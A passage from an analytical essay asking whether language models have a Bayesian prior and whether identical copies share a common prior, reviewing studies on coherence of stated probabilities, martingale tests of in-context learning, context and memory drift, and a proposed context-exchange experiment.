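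A second defence based on convenience is that economists can represent differences in priors as something else, such as mistakes in handling information or unusual utilities. Suppose Ines will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if her gearbox is faulty. She may think a fault is 50% likely. Or she may think it is only 33% likely but value money twice as much in that case, because she would have repairs to pay for. Both descriptions predict the same price. In Hédoin's account, Morris replies that this defence again relies on an arbitrary rule that preferences may vary but probabilities may not. Relabelling also doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether Ines thinks a fault is 33% or 50% likely.

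A third defence is that people learn from a shared world. Savage often pointed out that after enough observations all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz describe learning as the typical justification for the common prior, but they show that it can fail when people are unsure how the evidence relates to the truth. If mechanics test Ruth's car a thousand times and it fails 600 of the tests, the gearbox may be faulty and the test may catch faults 60% of the time, or the gearbox may be sound and the test may give false alarms 60% of the time. Both explanations predict the results equally well, so the tests don't change the odds that each person's prior gave to the two explanations. Acemoglu and his co-authors found conditions under which even slight uncertainty of this general kind leads to large and lasting disagreement.

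Learning also can't explain why people would have the same prior before they saw any evidence, and Aumann's claim covers that case too. It might explain why people who have already seen a lot of evidence start a new question with similar probabilities.

Morris also objects, in a passage Lederman quotes, that the assumption doesn't fit the facts, because apparently rational people often disagree in public. The standard example is financial markets, where traders buy and sell huge quantities of shares from one another despite the no-trade theorem. One could still hold that all these people are irrational. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, by the economist Robin Hanson, accepts that people can often foresee that they will go on disagreeing, and asks whether this is rational. Hanson (2006) argues that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors.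 Traders' behaviour is therefore good evidence against the common prior as a description of people, but it doesn't settle what rational agents would do.

### Does the evidence permit only one rational opinion?

The most ambitious defence of the common prior assumption is that rational agents can disagree only if they have different information. It rests on the principle that a given body of evidence permits only one rational probability for each claim. Philosophers call this principle uniqueness and the opposing view permissivism. If uniqueness is true, all perfectly rational agents have the same prior, because they would assign the same probabilities if they had no evidence.

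Harsanyi believed something close to this. According to Hédoin, he thought that Bayesian principles, together with criteria such as simplicity and the principle of indifference, could specify exactly which probabilities a rational person should use in a given situation. Under the principle of indifference, possibilities we have no reason to distinguish get equal probabilities.

The principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to, say, one metre. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, a cube has a 50% chance of having sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If we treat all volumes as equally likely, the chance is only 12.5%, because a cube with 50-centimetre sides has an eighth of the volume of the largest. We have no reason to prefer length to volume, so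 two people could apply the principle faithfully and reach different probabilities.

Defenders of uniqueness can reply that this shows only that we have not yet found the right rule. They also have an argument against permissivism from the philosopher Roger White. If the evidence in a trial permits a juror either to believe or to disbelieve that the defendant is guilty, White argues, the juror might just as well take a pill that produces one of the two opinions at random, which seems absurd. Miriam Schoenfield answers that the juror has standards for weighing evidence and thinks they are more likely to lead to the truth than a pill would be. The choice isn't arbitrary from the juror's own point of view, even if another juror with other standards could rationally come to the opposite view.

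I find neither side's argument

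## Does a language model have a prior?

Two copies of a language model can share a prior only if the model has one. Harsanyi and Aumann define their agents as having probabilities for states of the world. A language model instead assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and researchers use the word "prior" for several different things they extract from the model.

A developer could try to measure a language model's prior probability that a used car's gearbox is faulty in three ways. She could give the model the words "The mechanic opened the gearbox and found that it was" and compare the next-token probabilities of "faulty" and "fine". She could ask it how likely a fault is, with no other context. Or she could show it test results from many cars and watch its predictions change. If an agent could make the same predictions by starting with a distribution over hypotheses, such as different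 fault rates, and conditioning on the results, that distribution is the model's implied prior. Ruth would answer from one table of numbers whichever method the developer used, but a language model may give unrelated answers, or have no implied prior at all.

### Probabilities of words and probabilities of events

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured next-token probabilities for 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model they tried gave heads a higher probability than tails. Even when the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, models without instruction training generally still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%.

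Gupta and colleagues call this a prior, but it may only show that people write "heads" more often than "tails". A model could give the word "heads" a probability of 70% here and still answer "50%" when asked for the chance of heads. These numbers would not conflict, because the 70% is for the next word in a text and the 50% is for a coin landing heads. Konigsberg makes the same point about stated probabilities in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*. A model may output "the probability of rain tomorrow is 70%" because that sentence is a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned that probability to rain.

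Inferring a credence (a degree of belief in a claim about the world) from a probability for text requires an assumption about how the text was produced. If the text is a log that an honest mechanic fills in for every car, the probability of "faulty" as the next word should be close to the probability of a fault. In an online forum, it would probably be higher than the probability of a fault, because people seldom write about gearboxes that work.

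In one sense, a language model has an exact prior. Its next-token probabilities multiply to give a probability for every possible text, and reading a context amounts to conditioning on the text beginning with that context. Copies with identical weights therefore have a common prior over texts, and Aumann's theorem would apply to them if the claims in dispute were about which text comes next. But a claim like "the gearbox is faulty" corresponds to a set of states of the world, and the distribution over texts doesn't specify which texts are true.

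### Do stated probabilities fit together?

One could instead treat the model's stated probabilities as its credences. They can come from a single prior only if they obey the rules of probability, and researchers can check whether they do without knowing the right answers.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1. When Li and colleagues read the probabilities from the model's next-token probabilities for "yes" and "no", the sum was off by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model leaned towards "no" on both questions. When they asked the model to write its probabilities down, the sum was off by 0.122 and tended to be too high. The same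 weights therefore gave two different sets of probabilities, and neither set was coherent.

They had switched off the model's reasoning, and newer models that reason before answering do much better on some tests. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) showed seven frontier models short records, such as the past accuracy of a news source that had reported a claim. In separate conversations, the models gave the probability of the claim, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim in each case, given a careful source and given a careless one. If a model gives 70% for "careful", 90% for the claim given a careful source and 40% given a careless one, its probability for the claim should be 75% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4).

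GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, or 0.08 and 0.12 in log odds. The worst model, Claude Haiku 5.5, missed by 0.37 in log odds. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to see whether the errors persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average error, 0.26, and their errors varied about equally with the wording. But GLM's errors were centered on zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them, while Gemini's were centered on other values, so part of the error would remain. One could perhaps describe GLM as having a prior that its answers reflect with some noise, but averaging Gemini's answers would not make them consistent with a single prior.

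All the models were nearly coherent when the records stated every number and the question was about a single claim. They did worse when they had to turn phrases like "most sources are careful" into numbers and combine several claims. DeepSeek V4-Pro made some persistent errors even when given every number. Coherence also depends on which rule is tested. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A in English, but it failed 29% of the checks that its probabilities moved in only one direction as a dose increased.

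Potash's questions included the relevant evidence, so the answers tell us little about the opinions a model has before it reads anything. Coherent answers also show only that some prior would produce them, and many priors that differ on other questions would produce the same answers.

### Learning from context as Bayesian inference

The case for an implied prior comes from in-context learning. Given a few examples of a task in a prompt, a language model can often do the task on a new case without any change to its weights. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and co-authors proposed that the model is implicitly doing Bayesian inference. To predict a long document well, a model must infer the topic and style that run through it. On this account, pretraining gives the model something like a prior distribution over the hidden "concepts" that could underlie a text. The examples in a prompt are evidence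 about the concept, and the model predicts the next case by conditioning on them.

The coin experiments partly support this. When Gupta and colleagues put a series of flips in the prompt, the models' predictions moved towards the frequency in the series, and recent flips had more weight. When the researchers switched from a coin with 75% heads to one with 25% heads halfway through, a Bayesian calculation that gradually discounted old flips matched the models' predictions better than one that counted all flips equally. A Bayesian would discount old flips if they thought the coin might change, but not if they were sure it never did.

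### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the Bayesian account with what they call the martingale property. Suppose the order of some observations carries no information, as with repeated flips of one coin. After n observations z₁, …, zₙ, a model's forecast for the next one should equal its forecast for any later one:

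p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k ≥ 1.

In plain words, a model shouldn't change its forecast, on average, by making up further observations and reading them.

In Aumann's coin example, an agent who has seen one head gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Suppose she imagines that flip. Heads, with probability 2/3, would raise her forecast for the following flip to 3/4, and tails, with probability 1/3, would lower it to 1/2. Her average forecast is still 2/3. If a model's forecast instead went to 80% after imagined heads and 50% after imagined tails, its average would rise to 70%, even though it had seen no new flip.

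The property matters because of a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Statisticians call a sequence of observations exchangeable if an agent gives it the same probability in whatever order the observations come. Under mild conditions, the agent's forecasts are then exactly those of someone who has a prior over hypotheses, such as the coin's bias, and treats the observations as independent given the hypothesis. An exchangeable model must have the martingale property, so failing the test rules out an implied prior of this kind, though passing it does not prove that there is one.

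Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They had each model continue a series of observations many times and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian model.

| Observations in the prompt | Continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 zeros and ones, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of a one | 25 or 100 more | Most models passed over 25, with GPT-4 the main exception; failures were more frequent over 100 |
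| 100 numbers from a bell curve | 50 more | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| 80 patients described in words, with or without a symptom and a disease | 40 more | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models tested, both failed |

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. A bad choice of prior for the comparison can't easily explain the failures, because most sensible priors give almost the same forecasts after this many observations. Long continuations are a harsh test, however. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step would do so at least once in 63% of continuations of length 100. The researchers recognized this and relied mainly on short continuations, but most models passed the short test in the simplest case, sequences of zeros and ones.

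They also write that a model that fails does not follow "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning", which seems too strong. The model still conditions its distribution over texts. It fails to treat the observations as interchangeable, much as an agent would if it suspected that the coin might change. That suspicion would still be a prior, though a poor one for patients whose order in a trial carries no information.

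### Replies and newer models

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesians, since changing the order of the examples changes their predictions. They found that after 256 yes-or-no outcomes, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters did worse than a Bayesian by 0.020 bits per prediction, which is roughly like giving the actual outcome a probability of 49.3% instead of 50%. For a model twice the size, the difference was 0.011 bits.

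After 256 outcomes, copying the observed frequencies would work about as well as using any prior, so the short prompts are more informative. When a prompt gave only four examples of an outcome with four possible values, the smaller model's predictions, averaged over different orders of the examples, were much closer to the Bayesian's than to the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any value that has not yet come up. The model behaved as if it had some prior, but the experiment could hardly distinguish the prior that Chlon and colleagues used from a uniform one.

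Coins are also far from what most people ask language models about. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, adding each answer to the context. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it doesn't reach immediately.

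The accuracy figures make this hard to accept. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama's settled distribution favoured the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked once. When they first put five independent answers into the context, accuracy returned to 78%. The settled distribution therefore depends on how the process starts, and without those answers it can be less accurate than the model's first reply. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a stable average doesn't prove the martingale property either.

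A network can approximate a prior and still fail an exact test because its predictions drift slightly early on. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) discusses networks trained to predict from a prior that researchers have chosen. Even these become slightly too confident over the first few steps before they stabilize. Ordinary pretraining has no such explicit target, so *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) treats Bayesian prediction as dependent on a network's training rather than as a property of language models in general.

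Reasoning also changes a model's opinions in predictable ways. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's opinion before reasoning predicts how that opinion will change, using a separate model to estimate both opinions from the text. Across forecasting questions, debates about values and reviews of academic papers, the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. A Bayesian who began with overly cautious probabilities would also tend to move away from 50% as evidence came in, so this isn't conclusive evidence against Bayesian updating. But forecasts were less accurate where this tendency was stronger, so excessive caution at the start is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

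### Eliciting a prior

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses a method from psychology to find a model's prior, if it has one. The researcher shows the model some data, say 7 heads in 10 flips, and asks it to estimate the coin's bias. She then simulates new flips of a coin with that bias, shows them to the model in a fresh context, and repeats. If the model conditions correctly and picks each estimate at random from its posterior, the estimates eventually follow the prior, whatever data she started with.

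*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) points out that a model may choose its estimates deterministically. Suppose a model gives one hypothesis a prior of 80% and a rival 20%, and the simulated data are too weak to reverse the order. If it always names the more probable hypothesis, it will name the first one every time, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that its prior was 100%. The method thus assumes much of what one would want to test. It could still be useful for comparing two models, but their results might differ because of how they choose their answers rather than because of their priors.

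### What do identical weights guarantee?

Two copies with identical weights give the same next-token probabilities for the same context. Konigsberg calls this "as close to a 'common prior' as one could hope for" in a system that isn't Bayesian, but he denies that Aumann's theorem applies. In his view, a language model has no beliefs about the world, only a distribution over text. Two copies with the same prompt also have no private information, so if one answers 60% and the other 70%, the difference comes from random sampling. He calls this pseudo-disagreement and argues that it provides no information about the world.

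Konigsberg is right about copies with the same prompt. If Ruth asked two of them about her gearbox, she would learn no more about the car from a difference between their answers than from a difference between two answers from one copy. But copies that have read different documents have private information, as Ruth and Omar do, and his argument doesn't apply to them.

His argument about belief is also weaker than it looks. He says that beliefs need a subject with a stake in the outcome, and that a model computes a new output each time instead of revising an opinion. But Aumann's proof needs only a probability function, a partition for each agent and conditioning, and a simple program that stored Ruth's table could supply all three. Konigsberg compares a network's internal signals of truth to a thermometer, which tracks the temperature without believing anything. But we still learn the temperature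 from thermometers, and when two disagree, we have a reason to check both. A model's output could likewise be evidence about the world even if the model believes nothing.

His better objection is that a model can give contradictory answers to the same question when it is worded differently. If no prior fits all the answers of one copy, none can fit all the answers of two. Copies with identical weights are incoherent in the same way, but they can still disagree. If one copy had to judge whether the gearbox is faulty and another whether it is sound, both could say "probably not" with the next-token probabilities that Li and colleagues measured.

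How much this matters depends on the model and the question. In Potash's tests, the best models were within about two percentage points of coherence, which is small compared with the gap between Ruth's 43% and Omar's 8%. For such questions, it seems reasonable to treat copies as having approximately a common prior. When a model's answers shift a lot with the wording, some of the disagreement among its copies will come from how people phrased the question.

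### Several agents in one network

A model may contain several priors rather than one. Lee and colleagues propose a theory in which a network's output is a logarithmic pool of subagents with different distributions. They prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability can be written as a pool of any number of distinct subagents.

Because the result is so general, the existence of such a decomposition is no evidence of separate agents. The earlier pool of subagents at 20% and 50% gives the same 33% as an equally weighted pool at 10% and 69%, and one could decompose a "33%" written on a slip of paper in the same ways. Lee and colleagues say that the components need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model.

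Watching the network learn might not distinguish a pool of subagents from a single agent either. A failed test adds 1.10 to the log odds of each subagent that reads the test as Ruth does, so it also adds 1.10 to their weighted average. From outside, the pool behaves exactly like one agent who started at 33%.

A mixture of hypotheses is also a single prior. An agent who thinks the rate of gearbox faults may be 10% or 40% has one prior that covers both possibilities, and she shifts weight to whichever predicts the evidence better. A model that predicts text may similarly spread its probability over many kinds of writer, some of whom trust mechanics and some of whom don't. If the prompt suggests a suspicious writer, the model may output a higher probability of a fault, even though the prompt contains no new information about the car. This is ordinary conditioning on a single prior over text,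 but it looks like a switch to a different prior if the output is read as the model's opinion about gearboxes.

To show that a network contains several priors, researchers would need to find parts of it that carry different probabilities for the same claim, and show that changing one part alters the output as the theory predicts. Chlon and colleagues ran a similar test for evidence. They found internal signals in Qwen2.5-7B that encoded the running counts in a series of zeros and ones. When they copied those signals from one prompt into another with different counts, the prediction moved more than 80% of the way to what it had been for the first prompt, while copying random signals had almost no effect. The experiment located a record of what the model had read, but not a subagent with its own probabilities.

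## Do identical copies diverge through context and memory?

Any systematic difference between two copies with identical weights must come from their contexts. Suppose a garage runs two copies of one model. One has read the report of Ruth's failed test, and the other has read the report of Omar's passing test. If each copy conditions on its report as evidence, the copies are in the same position as Ruth and Omar and should agree once each has read the other's report.

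But a context usually contains more than evidence. It may assign a role, phrase the question a particular way, list the documents in a particular order, or include a long argument with a stubborn user. If these things change a copy's answer without providing evidence about the gearbox, the copies may still disagree after reading the same reports. They would then not be behaving like agents with a common prior.

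### Random sampling

Some disagreements between copies come from random sampling rather than context. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) points out that the same query with the same stored memory can lead to different answers because models choose their words at random. Suppose a model asked about the gearbox answers 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% or 50%, each equally often. Two copies asked once each would differ by 8 percentage points on average. Answers from many copies would range from 30% to 50%, but so would answers from a single copy asked many times in fresh conversations.

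Repeated sampling separates random differences between two copies from differences caused by context. If someone asks each copy the same question 50 times, chance alone will usually leave their average answers within 3 points of each other. A 10-point gap would therefore mean that the contexts were having an effect. More samples would shrink the random part of the gap, but not the part that comes from context.

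In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave language models a few points on a curve and asked them to predict others, sampling 50 answers in each condition. When a model predicted all the points in one response, each value depended on the values it had already written. A response could look confident throughout and still differ a lot from the next sample. Someone comparing copies should therefore rerun the whole response, including any reasoning, which was a major source of variation in Smolin and Wilder's tests.

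### Is the context evidence?

Lei and Cooper also changed the prompt while keeping the known points fixed. The models predicted better when the prompt named the right family of curves, such as straight lines, and worse when it named a wrong one. Lei and Cooper call such prompts "effective priors", but they could equally be evidence. The statement "the function is linear" is information about the function if it is true, and a rational agent may believe it even if it is false, provided the agent trusts the source. Two copies given conflicting statements could exchange them like any other evidence.

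Another of their prompts, a warning that the known points did not determine a unique curve, is harder to explain in this way because a rational agent would already have seen that. The warning still made the models' predictions more spread out when they predicted each point separately, while an unrelated warning made little difference.

Earlier questions can also affect later answers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models estimated priors, posteriors and likelihoods (how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true or false). The estimates changed substantially depending on whether the models gave the likelihoods first or last, but rewording the scenario did not have this effect. So two copies that know the same facts might disagree because they answered the same questions in a different order.

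A copy playing a role may say things it would not say otherwise. For example, a model playing Aristotle will assert that the Sun goes round the Earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) investigated this with behavioural tests and with truth probes, which estimate from a network's activations whether it represents a statement as true. Assigning a role through instructions or examples in the prompt changed what models said but had little effect on this internal representation. Some kinds of training changed the representation more.

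Two copies in different roles may disagree in words while representing much the same things as true. Asking both to step out of character before giving a probability might remove most of the disagreement. But a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones could easily miss a change in probability from 43% to 50%. And a user who sees only the answers given in character doesn't benefit from the hidden agreement.

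### Changes of view after talking and reading

Ordinary use can change a model's stated opinions even when no one assigns it a role. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had them carry out a task that filled their contexts, and then asked again (*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*).

In two of the tasks, another model tried to change the first model's position. The researchers paired models from different developers and used 30 requests that raised safety concerns and 30 moral dilemmas. The models either debated freely, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds using a single technique: facts, values, social norms, empathy or the endorsement of respected people.

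In the other two tasks, the model studied a conservative or progressive text, such as *The Conservative Mind* or *Development as Freedom*, without anyone arguing with it. It either read up to 80,000 words of the text or researched it on the web. Before and after, it answered 51 survey questions on political issues such as gun control.

Geng and colleagues measured stated belief by having the model choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. In the debates and persuasion, they also asked it to rate its agreement from 0 to 100. To measure behaviour, they gave the model a practical task in which each available tool or action, such as choosing a vegan restaurant, implied a stance. Another model then judged which stance the choice reflected. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the stance changed.

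| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: action | Reading: stated | Reading: action | Research: stated | Research: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
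| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases after a debate, and in 72.7% when the other model argued from facts. Debate moved its view an average of 29.2 points away from its original side on the 0 to 100 scale. Grok 4 changed its view in 27.2% of cases after reading. Debate results depend on the opponent. Claude often refused the safety requests, and Geng and colleagues think this made it better at convincing the other model that a request was harmful. All six models date from 2025, so current ones may well behave differently.

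The models' tool use only loosely matched their stated beliefs. After debates, Claude changed its actions much more often than its stated views, and DeepSeek did the reverse. Under persuasion, stated views changed in the first few rounds, while actions changed more as the conversation went on. Similar rates of change, such as Claude's after reading, do not show that views and actions changed on the same questions.

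Random sampling could explain part of these numbers. A model that supports a statement 60% of the time will give different answers 48% of the time if someone asks it twice. Geng and colleagues ran each pair of models with three random seeds and recommend using more. But sampling can't explain why the models' stated views consistently moved towards the politics of the text they had read.

That pattern is also hard to reconcile with conditioning. A Bayesian who is about to read a conservative book expects it to contain arguments for conservative policies. She may find them better or worse than she expected, but she can't expect them to move her towards the author's side on average, because if she did, she should have moved already. This is the reasoning behind Aaronson's example of Alice and Bob. However, it applies only to beliefs. A view on gun control also depends on values, which can change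 while the probabilities a person assigns to facts stay the same.

Geng and colleagues tested whether the texts changed models' views through topic-relevant information. They removed the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic from six texts, up to 200 at a time. Grok 4 changed its view in 90% of cases after reading the complete conservative texts, and in 83% to 90% of cases after reading them without these sentences. The researchers concluded that the framing of the whole text mattered more than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed its view in 77% to 90% of cases after reading only the topic-relevant sentences. Either part of the text seems to have been enough to change its view, so these results don't show which part had this effect in the complete texts.

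The persuasion results also give some support to the idea that information wasn't essential. Facts worked best on GPT-5, but empathy changed its stated view in 65.7% of cases and appeals to values did so in 60.8%. Empathy was arguably relevant, since the questions were partly moral. It would be more troubling if a moving story about a mechanic changed a copy's probability that a gearbox was faulty.

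### Separating revision from drift

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision, a change of opinion caused by new evidence, from drift, a change caused by the influence of the conversation. Its benchmark tests how well models track a user's beliefs, so it does not measure the models' own beliefs. It contains 2,400 partly synthetic histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, including sessions where the user receives new evidence and sessions without new evidence where the model has an opportunity to nudge the user.

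The Evidence Sensitivity Index is the proportion of evidence sessions in which a model notably changes its estimate of the user's belief, minus the same proportion for sessions that invite drift. A model that changes its estimate in 80% of evidence sessions and 30% of drift sessions scores 0.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.51, or 0.63 when software added relevant earlier sessions to its context. With the same addition, GPT-4o went from 0.38 to 0.42 and the smallest Llama 3 model from 0.14 to 0.19. These models are old, but the index is a useful idea that one could apply to a model's own opinions.

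Reporting the two proportions separately would be better for the question of a common prior. A model that changes in 50% of sessions with evidence and never without it also scores 0.5, but only this model would be free of drift. Myakala and colleagues also use a drift score, which multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's actual belief. If the user's belief stays the same, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score however much its estimate changes. I would give little weight to their finding that retrieving earlier sessions hardly reduces drift, because it relies on this score.

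A model that responds to evidence may still change its estimate by the wrong amount. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses 96,000 exercises built from published biological data. In one type, the model estimates the probability that a drug lowers a gene's activity in a certain cell line, first before seeing any experimental results and then after each of up to 16 results. The researchers measured each change in log odds and compared it with how often the claims turned out to be supported.

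Every model tested changed its log odds more than the outcomes justified. Qwen3-30B-A3B, when it answered without reasoning, changed them by about eight times the justified amount. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less.

Overreaction widens the gap between copies' opinions while they have different evidence, but the gap need not remain once they share it. Suppose both copies at the garage start at 20% and react twice as strongly as they should. After the failed test, one copy moves to 69% instead of 43%, and after the pass, the other moves to 3% instead of 8%. When they exchange reports, the two results cancel and both copies return to 20%. If both tests had failed, the copies would have agreed on a probability that was much too high.

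### How memory makes a difference last

Without stored memory, a copy usually loses its context when the conversation ends. With memory, a difference that began by chance can last for months. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that calls an online service and gets several timeouts. The service may be broken or just temporarily limiting requests, but many memory systems save only one conclusion, such as "the service failed".

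In a later session, the software retrieves this note and the agent avoids the service, so it never makes the calls that might have shown the note to be wrong. Liao and colleagues call this "self-reinforcing error". If a second copy made its first call an hour later, when the service was working, it would save a favourable note, keep using the service and collect more successes. The copies initially differed only in when they made that first call, which random sampling could have decided.

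Up to this point, the copies differ only in information. If they exchanged complete logs, both could see three timeouts followed by a hundred successful calls. But if they exchange only notes, each reads "the service failed" and "the service works" without learning how much evidence supports either. Aumann's coin tossers had the same problem when they told each other a probability without saying how many tosses they had seen. Copies that save only their conclusions may have only opinions to exchange, because they no longer have the evidence.

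To fix this, Liao and colleagues save several possible conclusions, each with its own probability. When new evidence of strength Δ supports a conclusion with probability p, the software replaces p with 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99. For example, if "the service is down" has a probability of 60%, another timeout of strength 0.5 raises it to 80%. This method had the best average performance on two benchmarks, one of long conversations and one of household tasks in a simulated environment.

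Liao and colleagues' method keeps alternative explanations in view, but it is not conditioning. Another timeout could raise the numbers for both "the service is down" and "the service is limiting requests", even if it was equally likely under either explanation and so gave no reason to favour one. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are not posterior probabilities over competing explanations. Pooling such numbers from two copies would therefore require more care than pooling the original logs.

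A saved note affects behaviour only if the agent retrieves it and acts on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests remembering and acting separately. In its example, an agent can recall a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing. Memory can also have too much influence. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) tests whether a stored preference distorts the answer to a factual question, and whether a stored claim overrides evidence in front of the model. One comparison repeats the same questions with no memory. A preference is usually not evidence about a fact, so if removing it changes the answer, the memory was distorting that answer.

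The most direct evidence that memory makes agents built on one model diverge comes from Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They simulated a social network of 50 agents, all running the same Qwen3.5 model. Each agent had a fixed character description and wrote its own memories. The researchers then swapped memories between an agent with a strongly authoritarian character and each of twenty others, without changing their character descriptions. On a set of personality measures, agents that received another's memories moved about 60% of the way towards the agent that wrote them. Swapping the character descriptions instead had a slightly smaller effect.

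When the researchers exchanged the memory and conversation history of two agents and restarted the simulation, each behaved as the other had, starting with its next turn. The researchers measured personality and behaviour, but beliefs about facts may respond differently. All twenty exchanges also involved the same authoritarian agent, whose memories may have been unusually influential. And since each agent received another's memories in place of its own, the experiment can't show whether two agents with the same combined memories would agree.

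*Drift No More?* (2025) compared a model's behaviour in long conversations with that of a reference model given the same conversation, and found that the difference between them did not grow without limit. This is reassuring about the effect of long contexts alone, but two copies with different memories could each settle into stable behaviour and still differ greatly from each other.

### The context-exchange experiment

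To find out how much of a disagreement between two diverged copies comes from different information, a researcher could give both the same combined record and measure the disagreement that remains. She has to vary something that a rational agent would ignore, such as the order of the documents, because copies given exactly the same text and nothing else would assign the same probabilities however badly the model reasoned.

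She could proceed as follows.

1. Give one copy ten mechanics' reports and the other copy ten different reports about the same car. Ask each for a probability in 50 fresh runs, and record the gap between their average log odds.
2. Give both copies all twenty reports in the same order, without their earlier conversations. Any gap is now sampling error, so this step shows how small a difference the experiment can detect.
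3. Give each copy its own ten reports first and the other copy's ten afterwards. A gap larger than in step 2 comes from the order.
4. Repeat step 3 with each copy's role, saved notes and earlier answers still in its context. Any further gap comes from these.

Suppose the copies start at 43% and 8%, a gap of 2.16 in log odds, and are at 24% and 17% after step 3. The gap is then 0.43, so exchanging evidence has removed about 80% of it. If step 4 raises the gap to 1.5, the copies' histories are affecting them in ways that the reports can't explain.

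The researcher should tell the copies that the reports are in random order, since a model might otherwise reasonably trust later ones more. The researcher should also check that the answers change sensibly with the evidence, because two copies that ignored every report would have no gap between their answers.

Igoe and colleagues come closest to this experiment. They kept the evidence fixed and changed its order, which bears on the same requirement as the martingale tests. One version of Qwen3, which they had trained to output probabilities directly, favoured early evidence by 0.23 in log odds. That is enough to move a copy from 50% to 56%, and is about a fifth of the effect of one failed gearbox test. Letting a model reason before answering roughly halved a bias of that size. The results on order cover only Qwen3 and versions of it, and the models had no roles, memories or earlier arguments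 to carry over.

They also tested whether one supporting and one opposing result together changed the log odds by the sum of their separate effects. The untrained Qwen3, answering without reasoning, was off by 1.74, more than the effect of a failed gearbox test. Adding up how far each copy moved on its own therefore isn't a reliable way to work out what copies would say after pooling their evidence, so someone has to give a copy the whole record and ask it.

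Lei and Cooper found a similar dependence on order in their curve-fitting task. They compared language models with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method whose predictions depend on which points it has received but not on their order. The language models could end in different states when given the same points in a different order. Lei and Cooper had not asked the models to reason first, so models that reason might do better.

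If copies disagree because they read the same evidence in different orders, one can average a model's answers over many random orders. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) uses this method to separate what the evidence supports from the effects of its order. Two copies with nothing else in their contexts would get almost the same average over enough orders, because they have the same weights. That average could still be wrong if the model misreads the evidence in every order.

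## Does fine-tuning change a shared prior?

Suppose one company fine-tunes a base model on a garage's repair records and another fine-tunes the same model on conversations with happy car owners. If the two models disagree about Ruth's gearbox, showing both the same test reports may not resolve the disagreement, because neither can pass on what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. Whether they still have a common prior depends on how closely fine-tuning resembles conditioning on the training data.

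### Fine-tuning by reward as a Bayesian update

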